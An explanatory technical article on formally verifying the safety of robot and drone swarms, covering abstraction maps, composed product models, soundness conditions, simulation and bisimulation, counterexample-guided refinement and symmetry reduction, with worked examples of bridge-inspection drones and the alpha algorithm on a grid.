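# Verifying a swarm as a whole: abstraction maps, composed models and their soundness

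## What does it mean to verify a whole swarm?

A swarm is a group of robots, drones or programs that work together, usually without a central controller. Each member follows its own rules and reacts to what it senses and to messages from nearby members, and these interactions produce the group's behaviour. Verifying a swarm means showing, by proof or by exhaustive computer search, that the group's behaviour meets a stated requirement. Safety requirements concern what must never happen, such as two drones colliding or a robot blocking a fire exit.

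Engineers can write such requirements for a single robot in the usual way. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) points out that in a swarm, the behaviour that matters is that of the whole, which nobody has explicitly programmed. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) therefore calls for requirements at two levels, the individual robot and the system.

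### States and the verification question

Each member of the swarm is an agent. An agent's local state is everything about it that affects what it does next, such as its position, speed, battery level and current task. The joint state is the list of all the agents' local states at one moment, plus the state of the environment where that matters. A transition is a step from one joint state to another that the agents' rules and the environment allow.

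Suppose ten identical drones inspect a bridge. Each is charging, travelling or inspecting. A drone can switch between charging and travelling, and between travelling and inspecting. All ten start out charging, and at most two may inspect at once.

Ten drones with three options each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states. In general, n agents with k local states each have kⁿ. The limit of two depends only on how many drones are inspecting, so for this purpose the swarm can be described by the number of drones charging, travelling and inspecting. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy*, a 2020 paper on systems of indistinguishable agents with finitely many local states, uses the term "configuration" for such a vector of counts. The number of vectors is (n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!), which is 66 for the drones. One vector can stand for many joint states. For example, "four charging,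 four travelling, two inspecting" covers 3,150.

The saving grows with the swarm. A hundred drones have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ joint states but only 5,151 count vectors. The number of count vectors also grows as the agents become more complicated, and ten drones with twenty local states each already have some 20 million.

Verification compares two sets of joint states. The allowed set contains every joint state that satisfies the safety constraints. For the drones, it has 17,664 members, which correspond to 30 of the 66 count vectors. The reachable set contains every joint state the swarm can get into. To compute it, we start with the initial states and repeatedly add every state one transition away until no new ones appear. The swarm is safe if the reachable set lies inside the allowed set. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, also from 2020, states the same condition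 negatively, requiring that no reachable joint state fit a description of the unwanted situation.

The constraint alone determines the allowed set. The reachable set depends on the drones' rules, and a small change to those rules can determine whether the swarm is safe. If a drone starts inspecting whenever it reaches the bridge, all 59,049 joint states are reachable, and the swarm can break the limit in six transitions, with three drones taking off and then all three starting work. If a drone instead starts only when fewer than two others are inspecting, the reachable set is exactly the 17,664 allowed joint states, provided that the drones act one at a time, each with an up-to-date count. If they can act simultaneously, the swarm is unsafe again, because while one drone is inspecting, two travelling drones can each count one, start at the same instant and bring the total to three without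 breaking their rule.

### Three kinds of safety constraint

Some constraints apply to each agent, some to each pair, and some to the aggregate. Cheng, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Swarm-STL*, a framework for planning the motion of large swarms, write all of them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. In slightly simplified form, with xᵢ for the local state of agent i and pᵢ for its position:

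| Constraint on | Condition at every moment | Checks for ten drones |
|---|---|---|
| each agent | γ(xᵢ) ≥ 0 for every i, where γ is negative in the forbidden region | 10 |
| each pair | distance between pᵢ and pⱼ ≥ ζ for every i and j | 45 |
| the aggregate | at most m agents in zone Z | one count |

Cheng and colleagues describe the aggregate with a "swarm predicate", which is true when at least a given number of agents meet a condition, regardless of which agents they are. They use it mainly for tasks, such as getting enough robots to a site. Negating the predicate sets an upper limit, so "not at least three inspecting" expresses the drones' limit of two.

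Real requirements mix these kinds. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, studied five robots that fetch and carry items in a cloakroom. No robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, which is a constraint on each agent. No more than one may be in the amber zone around it, which is a constraint on pairs, because no two robots may be there together. Fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area. This last requirement is worded as an aggregate one, but with five robots it is a constraint on each agent, because 10% of five is half a robot and so none may stand still there. With fifty robots, up to four could, and checking the requirement would mean counting them.

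When a constraint applies to each agent separately, any combination of permitted local states is a permitted joint state. The swarm as a whole therefore satisfies the constraint if no agent ever leaves its permitted local states. Checking an agent alone still has to account for whatever the others can make it do, because a robot that swerves around another may cross a line it would never have crossed in an empty room.

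Minimum distances and limits on numbers lack that property. Two drones can each be in permitted airspace and still be in the same place. Any single drone may charge, travel or inspect, so checking each drone separately passes all 59,049 joint states, including the 41,385 that break the limit because three or more drones are inspecting. Checking pairs doesn't help either, because any two drones may inspect together, so all 45 pairs pass even when three drones are inspecting. Checking all 120 groups of three would catch the violation, as would simply counting the drones that are inspecting.

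### Sampling behaviour and covering it

A test flight or a simulation run follows one path through the joint states, so a thousand runs cover at most a thousand paths. Abeywickrama and colleagues ran their cloakroom scenario 1,000 times in a simple simulator, ten times in a detailed one and five times with physical robots. Robots entered the red zone at all three levels, and a single violation is enough to show that a system is unsafe. The absence of violations is much weaker evidence that a system is safe. If the drones' simultaneous start happens in one mission out of 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 independent simulated missions will miss it.

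Timing errors of this sort, known as race conditions, were a main concern in early work at NASA. *Verification of NASA Emergent Systems* (Rouff, Vanderbilt and colleagues, 2004) examined ways to verify a proposed mission to send 1,000 small spacecraft to the asteroid belt, where they might be out of contact with Earth for long periods. Race conditions depend on who sends what to whom and when, so sample inputs rarely expose them, and engineers who do see one often cannot reproduce it. The NASA group ruled out simulation as the sole means of verification because a harmful behaviour can be present in the system and never appear in a simulation run.

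Outdoor tests of swarms are also scarce. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 recent robotics papers on swarms and multi-robot systems. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and only 1% included one with more than three aircraft.

In model checking, a program takes a finite model of the system, computes its reachable states and checks each one against the requirement. If it finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, which is a path to the violating state. If it checks every reachable state and finds no violation, then no behaviour of the model violates the requirement, however rare.

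*Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2015) models robots that try to stay within radio range of one another on a grid. On an 8 × 8 grid, each robot has 64 positions, four headings and two modes of motion, which gives 512 local states, so three robots have 512³, or about 134 million, joint states. Of these, 68 million are reachable if the robots move in arbitrary order, but only 1.1 million if they take strict turns, although the model then needs an extra variable to record whose turn it is. The model excludes fully simultaneous movement because it would let two robots swap cells, which real robots cannot do. Such decisions about timing are part of the model and can change the verdict, as in the drone example.

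The verdict also holds only for the model that the program searched. Antuña and colleagues checked whether all robots eventually reconnect, which is a liveness requirement (something must happen) rather than a safety requirement. With three robots, the requirement held on a 4 × 4 grid but failed on a 5 × 5 grid, where one robot could drift apart from the others for ever.

Real drones move through continuous space, so no program can list all their possible states. The eight quadrotors that Phillips and colleagues flew outdoors each have a local state of three position coordinates and three velocities. Each drone repeatedly computes and broadcasts a box containing every state it could reach in the next four seconds, given a simple motion model and the GPS error. If a box it receives overlaps its own, the drone takes avoiding action. The box is an over-approximation, which means it also contains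 some states the drone could not reach under that model, so rough boxes cause false alarms. Two drones' boxes overlapped with a computing limit of 0.001 seconds, but a limit of 0.05 seconds gave the same drones tighter boxes that did not overlap.

### Deriving the swarm from its robots

The NASA group compared four formal languages for its spacecraft and found none of them sufficient alone. *Towards Dependable Swarms and a New Discipline of Swarm Engineering* (Winfield, Harper and Nembrini, 2005) argued for bringing the methods of safety-critical engineering to swarms. *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Winfield, Sa and colleagues, 2005) proposed a procedure for this. The designer specifies each robot formally, combines those specifications into one for the swarm, writes down the desired collective behaviour, and then tries to prove that the swarm's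 specification implies it. If the proof fails, the designer changes the robots' rules or lowers expectations and tries again.

Their example was the same kind of radio-connected swarm that Antuña and colleagues later checked. A robot drives forward, turns back when it loses contact and makes a random turn when it regains it. The specification of the whole is a conjunction:

Swarm = Robot₁ ∧ Robot₂ ∧ … ∧ Robot_N ∧ (π₁ ⊕ π₂ ⊕ … ⊕ π_N)

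Here πᵢ is true when robot i acts. The chain of exclusive ors is meant to make exactly one robot act at a time, in any order. Read literally, such a chain is also true when three robots act at once, which shows that a formal specification can itself contain mistakes. One target property was that, again and again, every robot has at least one other in range. Another was that, from some point on, every robot has at least k others in range. Winfield and colleagues noticed that a swarm split into separate groups of k + 1 robots still satisfies this second property, so proving it would not have shown that the swarm stays together.

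They reported that an automated theorem prover could carry out such proofs, though slowly, once they had rewritten the problem for a finite number of robots on a finite grid. They also admitted that their specification fell "well short" of even this simple algorithm. Among other things, it left out collision avoidance, so they could use it to reason about connectivity but not about crashes. Their lasting contribution is the method of deriving a theorem about the whole swarm from the rules that each robot follows.

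### Two routes

The conjunction above is a composed model: one model built from the models of all the agents and, where needed, their environment. For moving robots, Cheng and colleagues call the equivalent a "meta-agent", whose state consists of the states of all the agents. A composed model keeps all the detail of the individual models, but it can be too large to verify. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) reports that experiments with one line of composed probabilistic models had been feasible only for fewer than four robots.

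The alternative is an abstraction map, a function that sends each joint state to a smaller description. Verification then works on these descriptions. Cheng and colleagues replace a group of robots with its centroid and an enclosing ellipsoid, which take the same number of variables for six robots as for six hundred. Abeywickrama and colleagues count the cloakroom robots in each state instead of composing their individual models.

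For the drones, the map sends each joint state to its three counts. When a travelling drone lands on its charger, (4, 4, 2) becomes (5, 3, 2). The rule "start only if fewer than two others are inspecting" depends only on the counts, so a program can check whether the limit of two holds by searching at most 66 vectors. But the counts do not include positions, so they cannot show whether two drones are about to collide. A proof about a summary applies to the swarm only if the summary keeps the information the constraint depends on and includes every transition the swarm can make.

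People often combine the routes. Antuña and colleagues composed their three robots into one model but recorded positions and headings relative to one of the robots, which merges all joint states that differ only by a shift or rotation of the whole group. Similarly, one could compose the ten drones and then merge joint states with equal counts. One could also generate the count vectors directly from the rules of a single drone, without building the composed model. This is convenient for ten drones, but it matters more for a hundred, because there are then too many joint states to list one by one, while the 5,151 count vectors are easy to search.

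## When does a safety proof about the summary hold for the swarm itself?

Searching the 66 count vectors settles the drones' limit of two only if those vectors and their transitions leave out nothing that the ten drones can do. Write h for the abstraction map, so that h(s) is the summary of a joint state s, such as the drones' three counts. The summaries form an abstract model, which has its own starting states, transitions and unsafe set. A safety result about the abstract model holds for the swarm under three conditions:

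- Start condition: if the swarm can start in s, then h(s) is a starting state of the abstract model.
- Step condition: if the swarm can go from s to s′ in one transition, then the abstract model has a transition from h(s) to h(s′).
- Violation condition: if s breaks a safety constraint, then h(s) is in the abstract unsafe set.

The start and step conditions correspond to the definition of a sound abstract model in *S³* (2026), a paper on finite abstractions of continuous systems. The violation condition ties the model to a particular safety constraint. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues) uses a stricter version, in which all joint states with the same summary must agree on every basic statement in the requirement. For safety alone, it is enough to count a summary as unsafe if any joint state with that summary breaks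 a constraint.

The proof is by induction on the length of a run. Suppose that no unsafe state is reachable in the abstract model, and take any run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ of the swarm. By the start condition, h(s₀) is a starting state of the abstract model, so it is reachable. If h(sₖ) is reachable, the step condition gives a transition from h(sₖ) to h(sₖ₊₁), so h(sₖ₊₁) is reachable too. Therefore h(sₙ) is reachable. If sₙ broke a constraint, h(sₙ) would be unsafe by the violation condition, contradicting the assumption. So no run of the swarm ends in a violation.

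This argument holds for any number of agents and whatever the summary contains, but it assumes that violations show up in the listed joint states. A moving robot's transition takes time, and unless the model also accounts for what happens during it, two robots in the model could pass through each other between one joint state and the next.

The step condition can fail when drones start work simultaneously. They can take the swarm straight from (7, 2, 1) to (7, 0, 3), but an abstract model that moves one drone at a time has no such transition. A search of that model finds no violation, even though the swarm is unsafe.

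### Two robots and their centroid

Suppose two robots stand at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), in metres, and an obstacle fills a disc of radius 0.5 metres around (2, 0). The second robot is inside the obstacle, but the robots' centroid is at the origin, 1.5 metres from the obstacle's edge. If the summary is the centroid, and the abstract unsafe set contains only centroids inside the obstacle, a check of the summary does not detect the collision.

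The violation condition fails here, although the start and step conditions can both hold. If neither robot exceeds 1 m/s, neither does the centroid, so a model in which the centroid moves in any direction at up to 1 m/s covers every real movement. A more precise model of the centroid's movement would not reveal the collision. The check can also report a collision that has not happened. If the obstacle were at the origin, the centroid would be inside it while both robots were 1.5 metres clear.

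Enlarging the unsafe set does not make the centroid a usable summary unless something limits how far apart the robots can be. Without such a limit, for any centroid c, one robot could be at (2, 0) and the other at 2c − (2, 0). The violation condition then makes every centroid unsafe, so the model cannot be used to prove safety.

The summary has to include the swarm's extent. Let c be the swarm's centroid and r the largest distance from c to any robot. The map sends each joint state to (c, r), and a summary counts as unsafe when c is at most r + 0.5 from the obstacle's centre. A robot inside the obstacle is within 0.5 of that centre and within r of c. By the triangle inequality, c is then within r + 0.5 of the centre, so the summary counts as unsafe and the violation condition holds for any number of robots. In the example, c is 2 from the obstacle's centre and r + 0.5 is 2.5, so the summary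 counts as unsafe.

The step condition now applies to r as well. If two robots drive away from each other, each at 1 m/s, r grows by a metre every second, and the abstract model must include that growth unless the robots' controllers prevent it. *Abstractions for Planning and Control of Robotic Swarms* (Belta, 2008) designs controllers together with maps of this kind. One map gives a circle that encloses every robot. Another gives an ellipse that encloses a chosen percentage of them, so a proof that the ellipse clears the walls does not cover the robots outside it. In a simulation with 100 robots, steering the ellipse took 99 of them through a tunnel.

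The summary discards information even when it includes the swarm's extent. Robots at (0, −2) and (0, 2) have the same centroid and the same r as the original pair. Both are about 2.8 metres from the obstacle's centre, yet their summary is unsafe.

### Simulation and bisimulation

Simulation generalizes the start and step conditions. It is a relation between joint states and abstract states in which related states agree on the basic statements in the requirement. Whenever a joint state has a transition, each related abstract state must also have one, and the two resulting states must be related. The abstract model simulates the swarm if every starting joint state is also related to a starting abstract state. An abstraction map is the special case in which each joint state is related to exactly one abstract state.

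A bisimulation requires matching in both directions, so whenever an abstract state has a transition, every joint state related to it must have a matching one. The drones' counts satisfy this if the drones act one at a time. For example, (4, 4, 2) can become (3, 5, 2), and every joint state with counts (4, 4, 2) has a charging drone that can take off. But if a drone needs a full battery to take off and the counts do not record battery levels, (4, 4, 2) represents some joint states in which a drone can take off and others in which none can. The counts still simulate the swarm, but the relation is no longer a bisimulation.

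Simulation is enough for requirements on all runs. Clarke and colleagues state the classic theorem for ACTL*, a formal language in which every claim about runs begins with "for every run" and negation applies only to basic statements. If the abstract model satisfies such a requirement, so does every system it simulates. This covers safety and some liveness requirements, such as that every run eventually brings all drones back to their chargers, as long as the models exclude runs that stop. *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for requirements with deadlines, provided related states have equal clock readings.

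A claim that some run exists can be true of the summary but false of the swarm, because the run may be one that the abstraction added. *Knowledge in multi-robot systems* (2025) gives the example of a discrete model in which a robot's position can change faster than the robot can drive. Such a model might contain a run in which a drone with a low battery gets home in time, even though no real drone could. The requirement that the drones always have some way of getting home combines a claim about all runs with a claim that some run exists. Simulation alone does not preserve this requirement, but bisimulation does. Grumberg (2022), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, distinguishes weak preservation, where only a positive verdict carries over to the original system, from strong preservation, where a negative one does too.

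The word "sound" means different things in different fields. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) requires a sound abstraction to meet a bisimulation condition, because in planning an abstract plan must have an executable counterpart. Safety verification needs only a weaker, one-way relation.

In continuous systems, even one-way matching may hold only approximately. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) studies a model of how people in a network revise their opinions. The abstraction rounds each person's stubbornness to a multiple of a fixed fraction, which keeps the abstract opinions close to the original ones but not equal to them. When the match is approximate, a safety constraint needs a margin. If every robot's modelled position is within ε of its position in the original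 system, the distance between two robots can differ by up to 2ε, so the abstract model must keep them at least ζ + 2ε apart to guarantee a separation of ζ in the original. Replacing a large swarm with a density also introduces an error that a safety margin must cover.

### Over-approximation and its cost

An abstract model that meets the start and step conditions is an over-approximation of the swarm. Clarke and colleagues call the smallest such model for a given map the existential abstraction. In this model, a summary is a starting state if at least one joint state that maps to it is a starting state of the swarm. There is a transition from one summary to another if at least one joint state that maps to the first can move to one that maps to the second. Adding starting states or transitions keeps the model sound but makes false alarms more likely.

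Even the smallest abstract model can violate a requirement that the real system satisfies. In one example, a traffic light goes from green to yellow to red, and the map merges green and yellow into "go". The step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to "go", which the abstract light can repeat forever. The abstract light therefore violates the requirement that the light always turns red again, although the real light satisfies it.

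For a large swarm, even the existential abstraction may be impractical to compute, since its definition refers to all the joint states. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long) shows how to construct an abstract model from a program without examining the full model. A common shortcut is to abstract each component separately and compose the results.

The order of composing and abstracting matters. In a second traffic-light example, a car may be driving at the next moment only if the light is green now, so it never drives on red. This can still be proved if the car and light are composed before green and yellow are merged. If the colours are merged first, the car may set off whenever the light shows the merged colour, and the light may turn red at the same moment. The search then reports a car driving on red. The same can happen in a swarm when each agent's model loses the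 detail that synchronised it with its neighbours.

Kim and colleagues remove variables from the description of each agent, also without building the full model. They tested this on a model of Estonian elections, with voters, an election authority and someone trying to coerce the voters. With four voters and three candidates, the full model had 79 million states. Their most effective abstraction reduced this to 400,000, but another left it at 79 million. With five voters, the full model ran out of memory, while the most effective abstraction still worked with six voters and three candidates. Removing a variable helps if the requirement does not depend on it and the remaining variables hardly depend on it. They saw no easy way to find such variables automatically and recommend asking someone who knows the system.

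### Refining a map after a false alarm

When a search of the abstract model finds a violation, a program can try to replay it in the original model. If the replay succeeds, the violation is real. If it fails, where it fails shows which summary merges too much. This method is called counterexample-guided refinement, and Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated it in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000).

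A variant of the bridge inspection shows the steps. To keep the example small, all ten drones are already in the air, each is either travelling or inspecting, and they act one at a time. They share two permits instead of counting one another. A drone takes a permit to start inspecting and returns it when it stops. In the joint state (i, p), i drones are inspecting and p permits are free, where p is 0, 1 or 2. The swarm starts in (0, 2), and the requirement is still that i never exceeds two.

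The first map ignores the permits and records only the number inspecting, as 0, 1, 2 or "3 or more". The state (2, 1) has a transition to (3, 0), so the abstract model has a transition from 2 to "3 or more". No run reaches (2, 1), but the existential abstraction includes transitions from all conceivable joint states. The search reports the path 0, 1, 2, "3 or more".

The replay goes from (0, 2) to (1, 1) to (2, 0), where it cannot continue because no permit is left. Clarke and colleagues call (2, 0) a dead-end state. They call (2, 1) and (2, 2) bad states because the replay does not reach them but they have the transitions that caused the alarm. The remedy is to split summary 2 into "2 inspecting, no permits" and "2 inspecting, permits left".

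A second search finds a path through the new summary: 0, 1, "2 inspecting, permits left", "3 or more". The replay stops at (1, 1), because the only transition from there to two inspecting drones leads to (2, 0). The bad state is (1, 2), so (1, 1) and (1, 2) must go into different summaries. The state (1, 0) is irrelevant to the alarm and could go with either. If it joins (1, 1), the third search reaches only three summaries: nobody inspecting, one drone inspecting with at most one permit free, and two inspecting with none free. None of them has a transition to a violation, which proves the limit. The map groups the 3,072 conceivable joint states into six summaries.

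If (1, 0) had joined (1, 2) instead, the result would have been another false alarm, because (0, 1) has a transition to (1, 0). Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split with the fewest new summaries is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program puts irrelevant states with the bad ones, which is quick and always correct but can create more summaries than necessary. It found a previously unknown bug in a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers after three refinements, where two other model checkers had failed to complete the verification.

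Refinement must end if the swarm has finitely many joint states, because a summary that covers a single state cannot be split further. It is not guaranteed to end for robots in continuous space or for a swarm of unspecified size. Unspecified size also calls for an extra precaution. In *Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals*, John, Konnov and colleagues (2012) verified broadcast algorithms for any number of processes, some of them faulty. A transition that is impossible with ten processes may be possible with eleven, so they deleted a transition from the abstract model only if it was impossible at every admissible size. For four algorithms under their intended fault limits, the safety requirement needed no refinement, and the two liveness requirements needed between 3 and 20 rounds.

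### Under-approximation

An under-approximation contains only behaviour that the original system has, but perhaps not all of it. Any violation found in it is real, but finding none does not prove that the omitted behaviour is safe. A thousand simulated missions, for example, are an under-approximation of everything the simulator could produce.

An under-approximation can also be built from summaries, by keeping a transition only if every joint state behind the first summary can make it. This removes the false alarms of the permit example, because (2, 0) has no transition to three inspecting drones, but it can also remove nearly everything else. If the original drones, which start out charging, ignore the limit, the swarm can break it in six transitions. But if the map records only how many are inspecting, the summary 0 includes the state in which all ten are charging. No drone can go straight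 from charging to inspecting, so the under-approximation has no transition from 0 to 1, and a search never gets beyond its first state. Kim and colleagues likewise found lower approximations of little practical use in their method, because at each location these could keep at most one combination of values for the removed variables.

| Abstract model | If the search finds a violation | If it finds none |
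|---|---|---|
| over-approximation | real, or a false alarm | the modelled swarm is safe |
| under-approximation | real | no conclusion |
| bisimilar model | real | the modelled swarm is safe |

The centroid check doesn't belong in any of these rows, because it can miss real collisions and report false ones.

### The model and the robots

All these guarantees relate one model to another. In the induction proof, "the swarm" is a set of joint states and transitions that someone wrote to describe the robots. If that description also lets only one drone move at a time, the count vectors meet the step condition and the proof is correct, but real drones that start simultaneously can still break the limit.

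Simulations can be chained, because if one model simulates a second and the second simulates a third, the first also simulates the third. The link between the robots and the most detailed model is a claim about physical machines. Flights can refute this claim, since one logged movement that the model does not contain is enough, but no number of them can prove it. Argument may still justify part of the link. John and colleagues model faulty processes only through their effect on how many messages the others receive. To justify this, they needed an argument from the theory of distributed computing in addition to the soundness proof for their abstraction.

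When part of the model comes from measurements, the guarantee depends on them. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses a probabilistic form of simulation, in which the abstract model gives a lower bound on the probability that the original system meets its requirement. The bound holds if the abstract model's sets of possible transition probabilities satisfy a stated condition for every abstract state and action. If the data lead to sets that are too narrow, the theorem no longer guarantees the bound.

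The outdoor flights of Phillips and colleagues show how many such assumptions a working swarm depends on. If two drones' boxes do not overlap, the drones are safe from each other until the sender's box expires, provided both move as the model predicts. The model extrapolates from a drone's current motion, so a gust or a new command can carry the drone out of its box before it computes the next one. The other drones also have to receive the box. All eight drones avoided collision when the ground station deliberately sent them to the same point, but on average each received only about 60% of the boxes it should have. The slowest message took 2.8 of the four seconds a box covers. If a box arrives after those four seconds, the receiving drone cannot tell whether it is safe from the sender.

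## How many agents can be combined into one explicit model?

The number depends mostly on the size of each agent's local state. The ten bridge drones are easy to combine, but three robots on a small grid can take hours to check.

### Building the product

The standard way to combine finite models is the product construction. Each agent has its own local states, starting states and transitions labelled with actions. A joint state consists of one local state per agent. A private action, such as a drone taking off, changes only that drone's part of the joint state. A shared action has several participants and happens only if all of them can take it at the same moment.

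The environment is one more component of the product. Suppose a server at the bridge hands out the two permits to inspect, and its local state is the number of free permits. A drone takes a permit to start inspecting and returns it to stop, and it shares both actions with the server. The server has no "take" transition when no permit is free, so no drone can start inspecting then, even if its own rules would allow it. The product has 3¹⁰ × 3 = 177,147 joint states. A program that starts from ten charging drones and two free permits and follows the transitions reaches only 17,664 of them, and in each of these at most two drones are inspecting.

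The product models the server as handling one request at a time. If two requests can arrive together and both receive the last permit, the swarm can make a transition that the product lacks.

### Who moves when

Private actions do not determine which agents move at the same time. In an interleaved model, one agent moves at a time, in any order, while in a synchronous model all agents move at each tick of a common clock.

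Without the server, drones that count one another stay within the limit if they are interleaved, but they can break it if every drone has to change its local state at every tick. In that case, all ten take off at the first tick, and at the second each counts no drones inspecting and is free to start. All ten are travelling after every odd tick and none are after every even tick, so the swarm reaches only 1,025 joint states, of which 968 break the limit.

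Neither model covers all the behaviour of the other. For example, the ten drones can reach a state with four charging, four travelling and two inspecting only in the model where they move one at a time. A model in which any group of drones may move at once covers both, but it has many more transitions, with 1,023 from the starting state compared with ten when the drones move one at a time.

*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026), a framework for verifying scenarios with cars and drones, interleaves decisions. If two agents are ready to switch behaviour at the same instant, one switches and then the other, with no time passing in between. If neither switch changes anything the other agent observes, both orders lead to the same state as a joint switch. Otherwise Verse explores both orders, which Li and colleagues consider sound. Exploring both orders would not be enough for the bridge drones,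 because the violation occurs only when two drones start simultaneously, and in either order the first to start makes the other hold back.

### The alpha algorithm on a grid

In 2005, Winfield and colleagues specified a radio-connected swarm that follows the alpha algorithm, which Nembrini had tested in simulation and on real robots. Each robot regularly broadcasts to find its neighbours, the robots within radio range, and turns round if it has fewer than α of them. Once it has enough again, it turns in a random direction, which keeps the swarm from collapsing into a clump.

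Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, composed two or three such robots and checked the product with the model checker NuSMV. The robots move on a square grid that wraps round, so a robot leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. Each robot has a position, a heading and a mode of motion. It detects others in the eight surrounding squares, and α is 1. The liveness requirement was that whenever a robot loses contact, it eventually regains it.

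They tried four timing assumptions, with two robots on grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 and three robots on 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 grids:

| Timing | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| all robots move at once | holds | fails |
| robots take turns in a fixed order | fails | fails |
| each robot moves once per round, in any order | fails | fails |
| any order, but no robot stops for ever | fails | fails |

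Under the loosest assumption about timing, one robot can take hundreds of steps while another stands still. In one failing run, a robot drives west forever while another drives south, and they never come within range. Dixon and colleagues did not expect this of real robots, which move at almost the same speed. Making the robots take turns also delays a robot's response to losing contact. Contrary to their first intuition, they concluded that simultaneous movement was the best model, because the real robots check for neighbours several times per step and two that lose each other turn back at nearly the same moment.

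This argument makes the other failures look like false alarms, but it also limits the positive verdict for two robots to robots that stay exactly in step. None of the four assumptions describes robots whose steps gradually drift apart.

The three-robot failure is more credible. Two robots drive north side by side or one behind the other, always in contact. The third starts out heading south, loses contact after one step and turns round, but by then the others are two squares away. Since all three move at the same speed, it follows them forever without catching up. The other two keep going because each still has one neighbour. Real robots with slightly different speeds might close the gap, but Nembrini had already identified the underlying flaw, that a robot or group connected to the swarm by a single link can break off without the rest reacting. Neither extending the radio range to two squares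 nor raising α to two removed the failure. Dixon and colleagues reproduced failures of the same kind in a separate simulation.

On a small wrapped grid, robots that drive apart may meet again on the far side, which could produce misleading runs. Dixon and colleagues proved that, when robots move simultaneously, a failing run that does not depend on the wrap-around also occurs on every larger grid. They could not extend their results to more robots in the same way. On a 5 × 5 grid each robot has 200 local states, so three robots have eight million joint states. On an 8 × 8 grid, letting three robots take turns in any order within a round requires bookkeeping that multiplies the number of joint states by 21, to 2.8 billion. The analysis of this algorithm for swarms of any size relies on counting the robots instead of listing them.

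### Adding messages

Dixon and colleagues computed contact directly from the robots' positions, so their model contains no messages. In *Modelling and verification for swarm robotics*, Cavalcanti, Miyazawa and colleagues modelled the calls and replies of the alpha algorithm in RoboChart, a graphical notation for robot software. They extended RoboChart with "collections", for which the designer draws one type of robot, specifies the number of copies, and marks which messages the copies broadcast to one another. A message can record its sender and restrict its receivers, so a reply goes only to the robot that called.

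A tool then translates the drawing into CSP, a formal language for processes that run in parallel. The combined model contains the N robots and, for each type of message, a buffer from every robot to every other. With two types of message, calls and replies, there are 2N(N − 1) buffers, or 180 for ten robots, each with its own state. The designer can enlarge the swarm just by changing N, but the model checker still has to search the resulting model.

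They checked for deadlock, where no component can do anything more. A single robot deadlocks in their model because no other robot is there to receive its call. Larger collections did not deadlock. Even so, they expect that verifying swarm applications will require theorem proving instead of exhaustive search. Messages in their model also always arrive, unlike those of the drones that Phillips and colleagues flew outdoors.

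### Merging symmetric states

A symmetry of a model is a relabelling of its joint states that preserves the transitions, meaning that s can go to s′ exactly when the relabelled s can go to the relabelled s′. An orbit is the set of all joint states that symmetries turn into one another. Symmetry reduction replaces the model with its quotient, which has one state per orbit. All members of an orbit can move to the same orbits, so the quotient is bisimilar to the full model and causes no false alarms, provided that each orbit contains either only starting states or none, and that the requirement does not distinguish between members of an orbit.

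Swapping any two of the ten identical bridge drones is a symmetry, and the quotient is the model with 66 count vectors. Antuña and colleagues described the swarm relative to one robot, which stays at the origin, facing north. When this reference robot drives north, the model moves all the others south, and when it turns, the model rotates the others around it. On an 8 × 8 wrapped grid, an orbit has 64 × 4 = 256 joint states, one for each shift and rotation of the swarm. Because the symmetry is built into the description of the robots, the model checker needs no changes.

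The relative description needed one extra two-valued variable, so the actual reduction in states was a factor of 128. When the robots moved in arbitrary order, the three-robot model shrank from 134 million joint states to about one million. When they took fixed turns, verifying three robots on a 6 × 6 grid took seven minutes instead of almost ten hours, and the largest grid that could be verified grew from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16.

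Even with these reductions, the check for four robots did not finish within five days on the 6 × 6 grid. On an 8 × 8 grid, each further robot multiplies the number of joint states by 512, which is more than the reductions save. Restricting the starting positions did uncover a failing run with four robots. Because this restriction is an under-approximation, the failure also occurs in the unrestricted model.

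Fixed surroundings can break the symmetry. Shifting the robots in the cloakroom might move one into the red zone in front of the fire exit, so the joint states before and after the shift cannot share an orbit.

Antuña and colleagues also wrote a second model of the alpha algorithm from scratch, with explicit collision avoidance and a memory of how many neighbours each robot last had. For two robots taking fixed turns on a 5 × 5 grid, the requirement holds in this model but fails in the one by Dixon and colleagues. The team ruled out their relative description as the cause, because applying it to the older model gave the same verdicts as the original description. They thought their new model was closer to the intended algorithm but left open whether either model was wrong. Both teams had worked from the same short list of rules, and exhaustive search cannot determine which model describes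 the robots.

Randomness adds to the difficulty because both models treat a random turn as a free choice. A run in which a robot makes the same unhelpful choice forever therefore counts as a failure, however unlikely it is. Probabilistic models can distinguish such runs from likely ones.

### Robots in continuous space

A hybrid automaton describes an agent that combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. It has a finite number of modes, such as cruising and changing lanes. In each mode, differential equations determine how the agent's position, speed and other variables change. A guard is the condition under which the agent may switch to another mode, and a reset gives the values of the variables just after the switch.

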